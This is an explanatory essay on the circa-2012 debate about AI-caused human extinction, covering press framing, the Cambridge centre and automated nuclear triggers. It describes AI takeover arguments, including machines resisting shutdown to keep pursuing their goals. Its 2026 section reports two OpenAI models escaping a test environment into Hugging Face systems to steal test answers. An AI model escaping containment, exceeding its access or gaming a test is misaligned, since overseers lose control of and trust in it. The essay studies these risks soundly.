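# Could advanced AI cause human extinction? The arguments on each side around 2012

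## What was being asked in 2012, and what could AI do then?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is about machines that did not exist in 2012. In this scenario, people build machines more capable than themselves, the machines pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and people can no longer switch them off. Around 2012, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and journalists argued over whether this could happen. This was just before a method called deep learning took over AI research, so they had little to reason from except the specialised programs of their day.

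Both sides tended to conflate three claims: that machines could kill many people, that they could kill everyone, and that this was likely enough to act on. These claims need different evidence. If a faulty automated weapon wiped out a city, that would prove the first claim but add almost no support for the second. Someone can also accept that machines might kill everyone and still see no reason to spend money on the problem, because they think the odds are tiny or that nobody has a remedy worth paying for.

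Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, came close to that last position. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed the subject off. He also doubted that the main charity working on it was a good use of donors' money. When readers pressed him, he replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were highly confident in that figure, but not on the basis of a story with enormous stakes and no serious empirical grounding.

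*Human extinction* means the death of every human being. A plague that killed 99% of people in 2012 would not have counted, because about 70 million of the world's roughly seven billion people would have survived. *Existential risk* is a broader term for the risk of extinction or of anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. This would include a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived.

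*Autonomy* is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It varies from task to task. For example, an aircraft may hold its course autonomously but need an operator's permission to fire.

An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can do. For example, an AGI could keep a firm's accounts, learn Portuguese and draft the plans for a bridge, without needing a separate program for each task. A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it excelled only at chess. Writers in 2012 used these terms loosely. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, for instance, Karnofsky (2012) used "AGI" for a computer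 vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which is a superintelligence by the definition above.

### From Butler to Joy

The idea predates the computer. In June 1863, Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, much as nature selects animals, and that they keep making machines better able to regulate themselves. Eventually, people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. The letter is playful in tone (Butler imagines steam engines courting) and does not predict human extinction. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, and he proposed destroying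 every machine immediately.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up the theme in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel, which had developed the same ideas.

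I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although people worried about AI have quoted the paper ever since. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, which others call a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He expected it to design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

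Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went beyond Butler and Turing's question of who would be in charge and asked whether humans would survive. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. His main concern was that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, but he also worried that people might come to depend on machines too heavily to turn them off. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

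### What AI could do

The AI of early 2012 was nothing like the machines in these texts. Its best-known success was Watson, an IBM system that had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson listed candidate answers, scored each one and, on the programme, spoke the one with the highest score. Karnofsky pointed out that it could instead display the list and let a person choose, as Google Maps does with routes. He put Siri, the voice assistant that Apple had added to the iPhone in October 2011, in the same class of specialised software.

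None of these programs could do the others' tasks. ScriptPhD's *Artificial Intelligence*, a popular account from January 2013, described robots whose conversation fell well short of everyday chit-chat, and said the field was very far from building a machine that could handle the variety of things a person does.

Machines were beginning to act in the physical world too, under supervision. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California with a person behind the wheel, ready to take over. The United States flew armed drones over the Middle East, with a human operator watching each one and having the final say on a missile strike. Still, Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, said in Live Science's February 2012 feature *Science Fiction or Fact* that the number of robotic systems able to fire on their own was already growing. Software could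 also do physical damage without a robot. University of Toronto Magazine gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that crippled Iran's nuclear programme in 2010 and that most observers attributed to people working with American and Israeli support.

In the autumn of 2012, a contest in labelling photographs changed the direction of the field. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures that people had sorted into categories by hand. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly competition using a subset of about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new picture, and it scored an error if none matched the label. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and 25.8% in 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

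Then Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. The network, now called AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4% with the supplied pictures alone and 15.3% with extra training data, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, a team from Tokyo (ImageNet, 2012). It learned from the raw pixels, while its rivals used features that engineers had designed, such as statistics of edges and colours. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the Toronto team trained it in about a week on two graphics processors, the chips that draw the pictures in video games.

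The 2012 winner improved on the previous year's result by more than nine percentage points, compared with a gain of fewer than three in 2011. The organisers called 2012 a turning point in their 2014 review, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. By 2014 nearly every entry used the 2012 winner's method. In 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.57%, below the rate of about 5% for a trained person on the same task. The organisers retired this part of the competition after 2017.

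Few people had expected this. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton as writing that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such networks until the 2012 contest. The three are hardly neutral, since the networks were their own work and later won them computer science's highest prize. But their account is supported by the contest's entry lists, which show no deep learning systems in 2010 or 2011.

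The image-labelling result is a fair place to end the period because it changed what people had to picture when they thought about advanced AI, though an image labeller is far from an AGI and the result proved nothing about extinction. Much of the argument in 2012 assumed that programmers would write a machine's goal into its code, where they could inspect it, prove theorems about it or leave it out. With a trained network, programmers write the training procedure, and the network learns its behaviour from examples. No line of the code explains why it calls one animal a leopard and another a cheetah. Anyone whose case rested on what programmers would write had to restate it afterwards, but nobody writing in spring 2012 could have been expected to know that. The cutoff is slightly blurred because some interviews and press reports from the same debate date from the following winter.

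### Who took part

The Singularity Institute, a small charity in California, argued hardest that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wrote at length on the forum Less Wrong. Its director was Luke Muehlhauser, whom it had hired as a research fellow only in September 2011. The Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had organisational problems, which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Yudkowsky conceded that he had lacked the ability to run the Institute, and Muehlhauser listed recent fixes as basic as consolidating its bank accounts. These problems are relevant to whether donors should have trusted the Institute with money, but not to whether its argument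 about AI was sound.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It studied several kinds of existential risk, including AI, until it closed in 2024. Cambridge followed with a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Waibel (2012), in *Robot uprising risk to be studied*, relayed a BBC report from that November, which said scientists at Cambridge thought it "dangerous" to dismiss the worry about machines.

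University AI researchers mostly joined the debate when a journalist called them, and they disagreed. Zilberstein told one reporter that he was not personally that worried. Michael Dyer of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the same reporter that machines would ultimately replace humans, perhaps not peacefully.

A much smaller group was trying to build AGI, and some of its members took the risk seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave an example in a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling his colleagues that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that he was right. The quote is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the Singularity Institute, but it does show that the Institute had listeners inside the industry.

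Alexander Kruel, a Less Wrong member, gathered opinions more systematically by emailing questions to academics and developers between 2011 and 2013. Gyrodiot's (2020) index of the series, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, and university researchers such as Michael Littman and Stan Franklin.

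The outside critics had no stake in AI research. Karnofsky was the most thorough of them, and Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, was probably the most widely read.

### The steps of the argument

Kruel's questions took the argument apart. He asked when machines would match people at science and programming, how much harder the next stretch would be, whether a machine might improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and only then how probable extinction was. Karnofsky did something similar when he set out the Singularity Institute's position in six points. His was a critic's summary, but Muehlhauser had read a draft and said that the complaints in it were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Reduced to essentials, the case needs four things to happen:

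1. Someone builds an AI of the required ability.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival.
3. It gains the power to act on those goals.
4. Nobody stops it.

Sceptics broke the chain at different places, and they often had little in common beyond the conclusion.

Zilberstein doubted the first step, at least for the time being. He told Live Science that the systems people were likely to build soon would have "specific abilities", and that they might watch over a region and perhaps shoot, but would not replace a general. His argument postpones the danger but does not rule it out. Even Dyer, who was worried, allowed a couple of hundred years for machines to become as smart as people.

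Graeme Hirst, who works on language processing at the University of Toronto, doubted the second step. He told University of Toronto Magazine that computers can be evil if someone programs them that way, and that people are behind the harmful programs that exist. On this view, a machine's bad aims come from a bad person. The concerned side argued, in Karnofsky's summary, that the things humans value are a tiny subset of the possible goals, so a machine would end up with the wrong ones unless its makers took great care, even if no one intended harm. Karnofsky himself questioned whether an AGI had to have goals at all. Like Google Maps, it might work out options and display them, without taking any action or having an aim that could conflict with anyone's.

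Munroe disputed the third step. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) quotes his prediction that any uprising would end quickly, with the machines broken down or stuck against the nearest wall. This was a fair description of the robots of 2012. The objection is weaker against a program that works through computer networks, and Stuxnet had already done damage that way.

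The fourth step drew the most practical objections. Zilberstein thought that simple safeguards would keep a system such as an autonomous border guard from threatening more people than its designers intended. He also thought that no nuclear power would hand its warheads to a computer that might have a bug. Both points assume that whoever is in charge will act sensibly, and Live Science noted that companies chasing profit and Cold War governments had not always done so.

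All the steps together are less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of extinction at about 6%. That makes extinction unlikely, but 6% is an enormous chance of everyone dying, so a sceptic who merely finds each step doubtful has not shown that the problem can be ignored. Karnofsky saw this and objected instead to the proposed remedy. In 2012 he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute built a superintelligence to its own safety standards and switched it on.

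## How was the question put to the public?

The people who took these steps seriously argued about them mostly on blogs, on forums and in academic papers. Newspapers and popular websites usually introduced the subject through a film, most often *The Terminator* (1984). In it, the American military gives control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer network called Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and then builds robots to hunt down the survivors. The comparison gave journalists a quick way to introduce an unfamiliar idea, but it also changed the idea, and readers who found the film silly could easily think they had answered the argument.

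### The Live Science article

In February 2012, Live Science published a feature that was more careful than most. It was part of a weekly series that assessed the plausibility of ideas from science fiction, and the blog Anarchivism names Adam Hadhazy as its author. Under a headline about whether a "robopocalypse" could wipe out humans, the article began with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, then gave half its space to each of two computer scientists. Shlomo Zilberstein was reassuring, while Michael Dyer described worrying scenarios in which robot arms races develop or people depend too heavily on robots. The article ended with a plausibility score of two out of four "Rocketboys".

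Hadhazy did not define the scale, so the score cannot be read as a 50% chance. He justified it by saying that military leaders and corporations "probably will not be so stupid" as to give a lot of autonomy to catastrophically strong weapons and critical industries, which is a judgement more about people than about machines. The blogger at Anarchivism accepted the same premises but thought the scenario "more than plausible", given how much stupidity armies and companies display. The two disagreed only about how often armies and companies make mistakes of this kind, and neither offered any evidence on that question.

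The format also made opinion look evenly divided, which two interviews could not show. Pairing one reassuring expert with one worried one gives that impression whatever the rest of the field thinks. The two men also did not fit these roles very well. Zilberstein, the reassuring one, said that people could already build a system able to destroy the world, and he would not rule out a doomsday scenario, while Dyer, the worried one, was thinking on a timescale of centuries.

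Hadhazy quoted nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff worked on the question professionally. The article came closest to their argument in its summary of the film, in which Skynet attacks because it treats its operators' attempt to shut it down as a threat to its existence. Hadhazy presented this only as part of the plot. The researchers thought a real machine might feel no fear or hatred and still resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal while it was off.

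### Why would the machines do it?

Reporters have to explain why a real machine would kill people, which a screenwriter can avoid by simply making the robot evil. Reporters' explanations in 2012 varied a good deal.

Jon Healey raised the question in *Be afraid*, a Los Angeles Times piece about a discussion at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. Two of the three speakers, Daniel H. Wilson and William Hertling, had written novels about wars between people and machines, and Healey advised readers to treat their comments with some scepticism. The third, Chris Robson, had founded a data analysis firm. Hertling said machines might decide that humans were a threat to the planet, or that people were so warlike that a robot's best defence was to strike first. Machines in films also attack because they have judged humanity in this way. In Hertling's fiction the machines hold back because, like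 Butler's, they need people, in this case to keep the electricity running.

Robson's example was odder, but closer to what the researchers had in mind. Software already traded shares for profit on Wall Street. If it were combined with something like the Stuxnet worm, he said, a trading program might bet against airline shares and then direct viruses to crash planes. Unlike the machines in *The Terminator*, this program would kill people to make money, without any malice towards them. Robson left out the hard parts, such as how a trading program would acquire viruses or how a virus would take over an aircraft, and crashed planes are a long way from extinction.

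Wilson, a novelist, was the sceptic on the panel. He pointed out that IBM's Watson had come from many research efforts, each solving a separate problem, rather than from one breakthrough. If progress continued in small steps, he argued, people would have time to deal with surprises. Hertling, also a novelist, replied that cheaper chips and free software toolkits would let hobbyists join the scientists, so progress could speed up. Their disagreement about pace was serious, though Healey admitted that the report had more than a dash of whimsy.

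*Evil Robots*, Janet Rowe's 2012 piece for the University of Toronto's magazine, asked whether America's defence computers might suddenly decide to wipe out humanity. Graeme Hirst said no, because a computer "by definition" cannot take a decision outside its programming. But he added that sometimes nobody can predict what a program will do. The designers of a program that monitors the weather and controls a dam's floodgates, for example, can easily overlook a crucial factor or interaction. Hirst classed such failures as human error, and gave the example of the software fault that helped cause the 2003 blackout.

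People concerned about AI could have accepted nearly all of that. They worried about a machine that follows its program exactly, with results its makers failed to foresee. Hirst and the Singularity Institute seem to have differed mainly over how capable such a program could become, since Hirst regarded fears of computer-made disaster as extrapolations from current thinking about cyber-warfare and terrorism. That difference hardly came up because Rowe had asked about evil. Readers were told "no" about rogue robots and, a paragraph later, were told how a badly specified program could flood a valley.

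Ross Andersen's interview with Nick Bostrom in The Atlantic in March 2012 came closest to how researchers themselves put the question. Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* brought parts of it to a wider audience. Andersen asked about extinction in general and let Bostrom choose which dangers to discuss. Bostrom named synthetic biology as the nearer worry and AI as a major risk in the longer run, once machines passed human ability. He also said films mislead because they have a "good story bias", as a story needs a hero, an evil opponent, some ups and downs, and usually a human victory. He said that if AI did drive humans extinct, it would not be through a battle with "robots with laser eyes".

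Anyone who used films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as a guide to human extinction was picturing a catastrophe that people survive. Screenwriters prefer wars that leave survivors to fight back, because a film in which everybody dies at once would have little story. Hadhazy joked that the doom in both films was only temporary, thanks to their heroes.

Bostrom, however, gave readers little to replace the films' picture of the danger. He said people would need to find ways to control a machine more intelligent than themselves and to make it "human-friendly", and that his colleagues were working on this. But he and Andersen spent most of the interview on the moral weight of future generations, puzzles in probability and whether we live in a computer simulation. A reader could finish it knowing that a serious philosopher feared AI, but not how the danger was supposed to arise.

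### The Cambridge centre

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. The conversation led to a joint essay and then a research centre.

*AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) appeared in August in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Price and Tallinn compared AI to a suspicious package. People now send robots to deal with those, they wrote, "but what if the robots are the risk?" They also quoted Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, Vinge had answered, "Yes, but only briefly", meaning that nothing would stop them from getting a lot further very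 quickly. Price and Tallinn were among the most sober advocates of the subject, but like journalists they used robots and a novelist to give the public a way in.

In late November the University of Cambridge announced that Price, Tallinn and Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, planned to set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk the following year. It would examine biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. But the university devoted most of its announcement to AGI, so the press did not invent the emphasis on thinking machines. The announcement began with I. J. Good's paper and mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

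In the announcement, Price and Tallinn also argued that the human brain shows matter can think in a container the size of a skull, which sets a fixed level of complexity for machines to reach. Computing power was doubling every two years, so they thought it irresponsible to assume that machines would never reach that level. This argument makes AGI look possible, but it does not give a date or show that AGI would be dangerous. To explain the danger, Price compared people to gorillas, which are dying out although humans are not actively hostile to them, because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans. People might one day be in the gorillas' position. He did not claim to know that this would happen, and he gave the uncertainty as a reason for studying it.

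Most of the coverage left out the comparison with gorillas, and much of it used the Terminator instead. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* ran under a picture of the Terminator, explained Skynet, and ended by saying that the centre would open the next year, "survival of the human race permitting". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the centre would study a "Terminator style" robot takeover, adding "(believe it or not)". SiliconANGLE's headline was *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat*. Metro's *Hasta la vista, humanity* described the Cambridge team as "preparing for a robot uprising", and its reporter wondered about an army of Arnold Schwarzenegger clones. Even Waibel, writing for a website about robotics, illustrated the news with a Terminator.

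Some of the reports changed the content as well as the tone. Price had said that intelligence might escape "the constraints of biology" this century or next. TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* turned this guess about when machines might overtake people into a warning that AI computers might annihilate everyone within two centuries. The BBC warned against dismissing a robot uprising, but put only the word "dangerous" in quotation marks. According to SiliconANGLE, the word came from an interview that Price gave to the news agency AFP. In the university's announcement he made the narrower point that if the risks were significant, it would be "an additional danger" for scholars to leave them out of serious study because they sounded like science fiction.

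Some reporting was more straightforward. An Associated Press story, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), reported Price's comparison with the animals that people have pushed aside by spreading across the planet and using up their resources. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed "robots that escape our control" alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. The BBC mentioned Skynet and showed readers a robot built to kill people, but near the end it quoted Price saying the worry was instead "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

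### What the films did to the argument

Public accounts most clearly lost the idea that AI could harm people through indifference. This was already happening in 2009, when Bostrom told Lindsay Patterson, a science writer, that a superintelligent machine could achieve whatever goals it had, so those goals had to be friendly to people, and that its makers might fail to ensure that they were. In EarthSky's *Are robot wars cause for real concern?*, Patterson described such machines improving and copying themselves, "possibly leading to – that's right, the Terminator". A robot war seems to require hostile machines, which Bostrom's argument does not.

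When the machine is portrayed as an enemy, a sceptic can ask why it would be hostile. Smithsonian Magazine did so in August 2012, arguing that a revolt "requires the robots to actually want to destroy us" and that perhaps they would not. This is a good objection to the film but not to Price's comparison, because a farmer who clears a forest can kill the gorillas without wanting them dead.

The films also focused attention on weapons. If the danger is an armed machine, the obvious remedy is not to arm it, and most of the reassurance in the Live Science article was of this kind. Keeping computers away from weapons is sensible, but it offers much less protection against a program that doesn't need them. Massimo Barbato, an author whom Metro consulted as an AI expert, recognised this. Amid jokes about Schwarzenegger, he predicted that an uprising would begin with something like Stuxnet, which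 might hit a nuclear power plant or a railway's signals.

Finally, the films made the concern easy for sceptics to dismiss. Smithsonian Magazine based its case for not worrying largely on Randall Munroe's joke about clumsy robots. A journalist who presents the idea as far-fetched, with a phrase like "believe it or not", can avoid answering the gorilla comparison. It is hard to know how far this swayed readers. Pictures of killer robots can also frighten people more than the evidence justifies, so the distortion may not always have favoured the sceptics.

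### What can be said for the films

Patterson's article suggests that the *Terminator* comparison also helped. When she first saw the film, she thought its future completely implausible. After talking to Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, she began to think it could happen. The film had given her a question to ask them, though it also shaped how she heard Bostrom's answer. The Cambridge centre benefited too. Within days, the BBC, the Associated Press, New Scientist and Metro had all reported on it, although it did not yet exist. Price told AFP that he wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community". Terminator pictures did not suit that aim, but a centre for studying several technological risks might have attracted less notice without them.

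The forecasts that the press covered were also not well supported. Hertling told his audience that a cat has about 10% of a human's brainpower, so when they saw a robotic cat walking down the street, human-level AI would be about ten years away. He said he would then grab his children and head for the hills. If computing power were the only obstacle and it doubled every two years, a tenfold gap would close in under seven years, so the ten-year figure is not absurd as arithmetic. But a robot that can walk down a street shows progress in balance and vision, and is little evidence of when a machine will be able to do science or write software.

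Barbato told Metro that scientists were "close to engineering a new life form" with more than human intelligence. Nothing in the AI of 2012 supported this. Tallinn's comparison with heart disease and cancer was more modest, because in the university's account he made it only in his "pessimistic moments", but neither that account nor Price's gives a calculation to support it. The worried side was often guessing about dates and odds, as a newspaper reader might have suspected.

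### The framing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that if companies automate AI research, the abilities of AI systems may grow faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention robots or extinction.

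The letter followed a real incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Nolan, they did so to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. This resembles Robson's trading program more than Skynet, because the harm came from pursuing a score, not from hostility. However, nobody died, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself.

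Headlines still overstated the letter. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported a call to slow down, but the letter asked for the ability to do so. The harshest criticism came from people who found the letter too mild. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former Singularity Institute. Soares objected that the opening line, which says a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", glossed over a dispute among experts about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it allowed people who disagreed about extinction to sign. He also cited a rough count that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so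 the letter cannot be taken to represent the whole workforce.

Public opinion had also shifted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But they worried much more about people using AI to harm others, which is closer to Hirst's view than to Bostrom's. People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from before the Hugging Face breach, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

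## Could an automatic system destroy the world on detecting the wrong conditions?

Most of the argument in 2012 was about machines that nobody could yet build, but Shlomo Zilberstein told Live Science that the technology already existed for an automatic system that could destroy the world. He said it could do so "intentionally or unintentionally" if it detected the right conditions.

Such a system would need hardly any intelligence, just sensors, a rule for when to act and a link to enough weapons. A smoke detector wired to a sprinkler works the same way, and burnt toast can set it off as easily as a fire. Nuclear states had owned the sensors, computers and missiles for decades, so Zilberstein's claim was technically sound, at least if "destroy the world" includes a nuclear war that leaves survivors.

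Zilberstein's point that real systems have narrow abilities is reassuring about Skynet, which makes its own strategic decisions, but not about an automatic trigger, which only has to recognise one set of conditions. His case therefore depends on whether governments would refuse to build a trigger for fear of a bug, and he said that "no one is going to take that risk."

### Kahn's doomsday machine

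Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined that the United States could spend about $10 billion on a *doomsday machine*, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders would put it out of an enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that read hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Kahn offered the idea as a near-caricature, to clarify how strategists were thinking about deterrence.

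To carry out an ordinary threat of retaliation, somebody has to survive the first strike and then be willing to kill millions of people on the other side, when doing so can no longer save anyone at home. An attacker might gamble that nobody would. A doomsday machine removes that weakness, because a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be ordering his own death and his country's. Kahn wrote that the machine would seem to be the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, barring such things as coding errors. He called these an important technical consideration, and they are the same problem as the bug Zilberstein described 52 years later.

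Kahn still rejected the machine. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later co-founded. A doomsday machine does very well on the first three criteria but fails the last two. If deterrence breaks down, he wrote, the failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Having officials make the decision instead of a computer would not solve the problem, because he thought no Western government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the entire world.

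Kahn also considered a more ambitious version, in which the computer would follow world affairs and destroy the Earth if the Soviets broke any rule on a published list. The Soviets would then rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Kahn supposed that the first paragraph of each list would forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

Kahn was once wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for the device, but he found that everyone he spoke to thought it unacceptable. He believed the two superpowers would not build one, mainly because both had so much to lose. His view supports Zilberstein, who also expected governments to refuse, but his reason applies less to a government that expects to lose everything anyway.

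### Perimeter

Kahn also warned of the *homicide pact machine*, which would automatically destroy the attacker's country but not the whole world. He thought it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. The Soviet Union later built something close to it. Soviet planners feared a sudden American strike would kill or cut off the leadership before anyone could order a reply, so in the 1970s they devised a backup called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand.

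*Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Bruce Blair's 1993 article for the New York Times, described how a Russian system of this kind worked, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, would send a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station's equipment would then monitor its link to the general staff and check for nuclear explosions nearby. If it lost the link and detected explosions, it would assemble a launch order and send it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, signalling the missiles below to launch without help from their crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one rocket relayed the order and a missile in Kazakhstan took off for a target area in Kamchatka.

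Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. If the team merely followed a routine, Perimeter was in effect an automatic trigger set off by its sensors. It had a *human in the loop*, meaning a person whose approval a machine needs before it can take a given action, only if the team could refuse.

Soviet documents cited in Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) suggest that planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a threatening period after warning the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch, though nobody outside knows how much freedom that person had.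 Documents are probably better evidence than engineers' recollections of whether the automatic mode was ever in use, but Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

Perimeter may also have made an accidental war less likely. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays an account that Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, gave to Wired magazine. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the same Wired article on the system's purpose. Wired dated the system's entry into service to 1985, and Yarynich and another source told the magazine that the designers wanted to restrain their own leaders. A leader who is sure that his forces can hit back even after his death has less reason to fire at the first doubtful warning. The secrecy around Perimeter fits this account, because a threat of retaliation cannot deter an enemy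 who has never heard of it.

The United States left the decision to people instead. Blair reported that senior American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation in much the same conditions, if they had lost contact with the national leadership and had signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

The Soviet government thus built nearly everything Zilberstein's system would need but, if Podvig's documents are right, did not remove the last person. This is weaker support for "no one is going to take that risk" than it seems, because leaders at least discussed taking it. The engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, although no one could have tested whether they had succeeded.

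### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers had been producing false warnings of nuclear attack since at least 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. The most alarming cases came two decades later. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs several of them from declassified documents.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. A National Security Archive publication puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command posts, bombers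 and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president on board.

The missiles came from software that tested NORAD's computers by simulating a Soviet attack. The simulation had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

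On 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers sent out a different error. Their routine messages reported that "000" missiles had been launched, but some of the zeros became twos, so first 2 and then 200 submarine missiles seemed to be on their way. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, which gave commanders grounds to call off the alert. The same error recurred three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Jimmy Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

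During one of these alarms, someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Robert Gates, who worked for him, recalled that Brzezinski heard first of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive placed the episode in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

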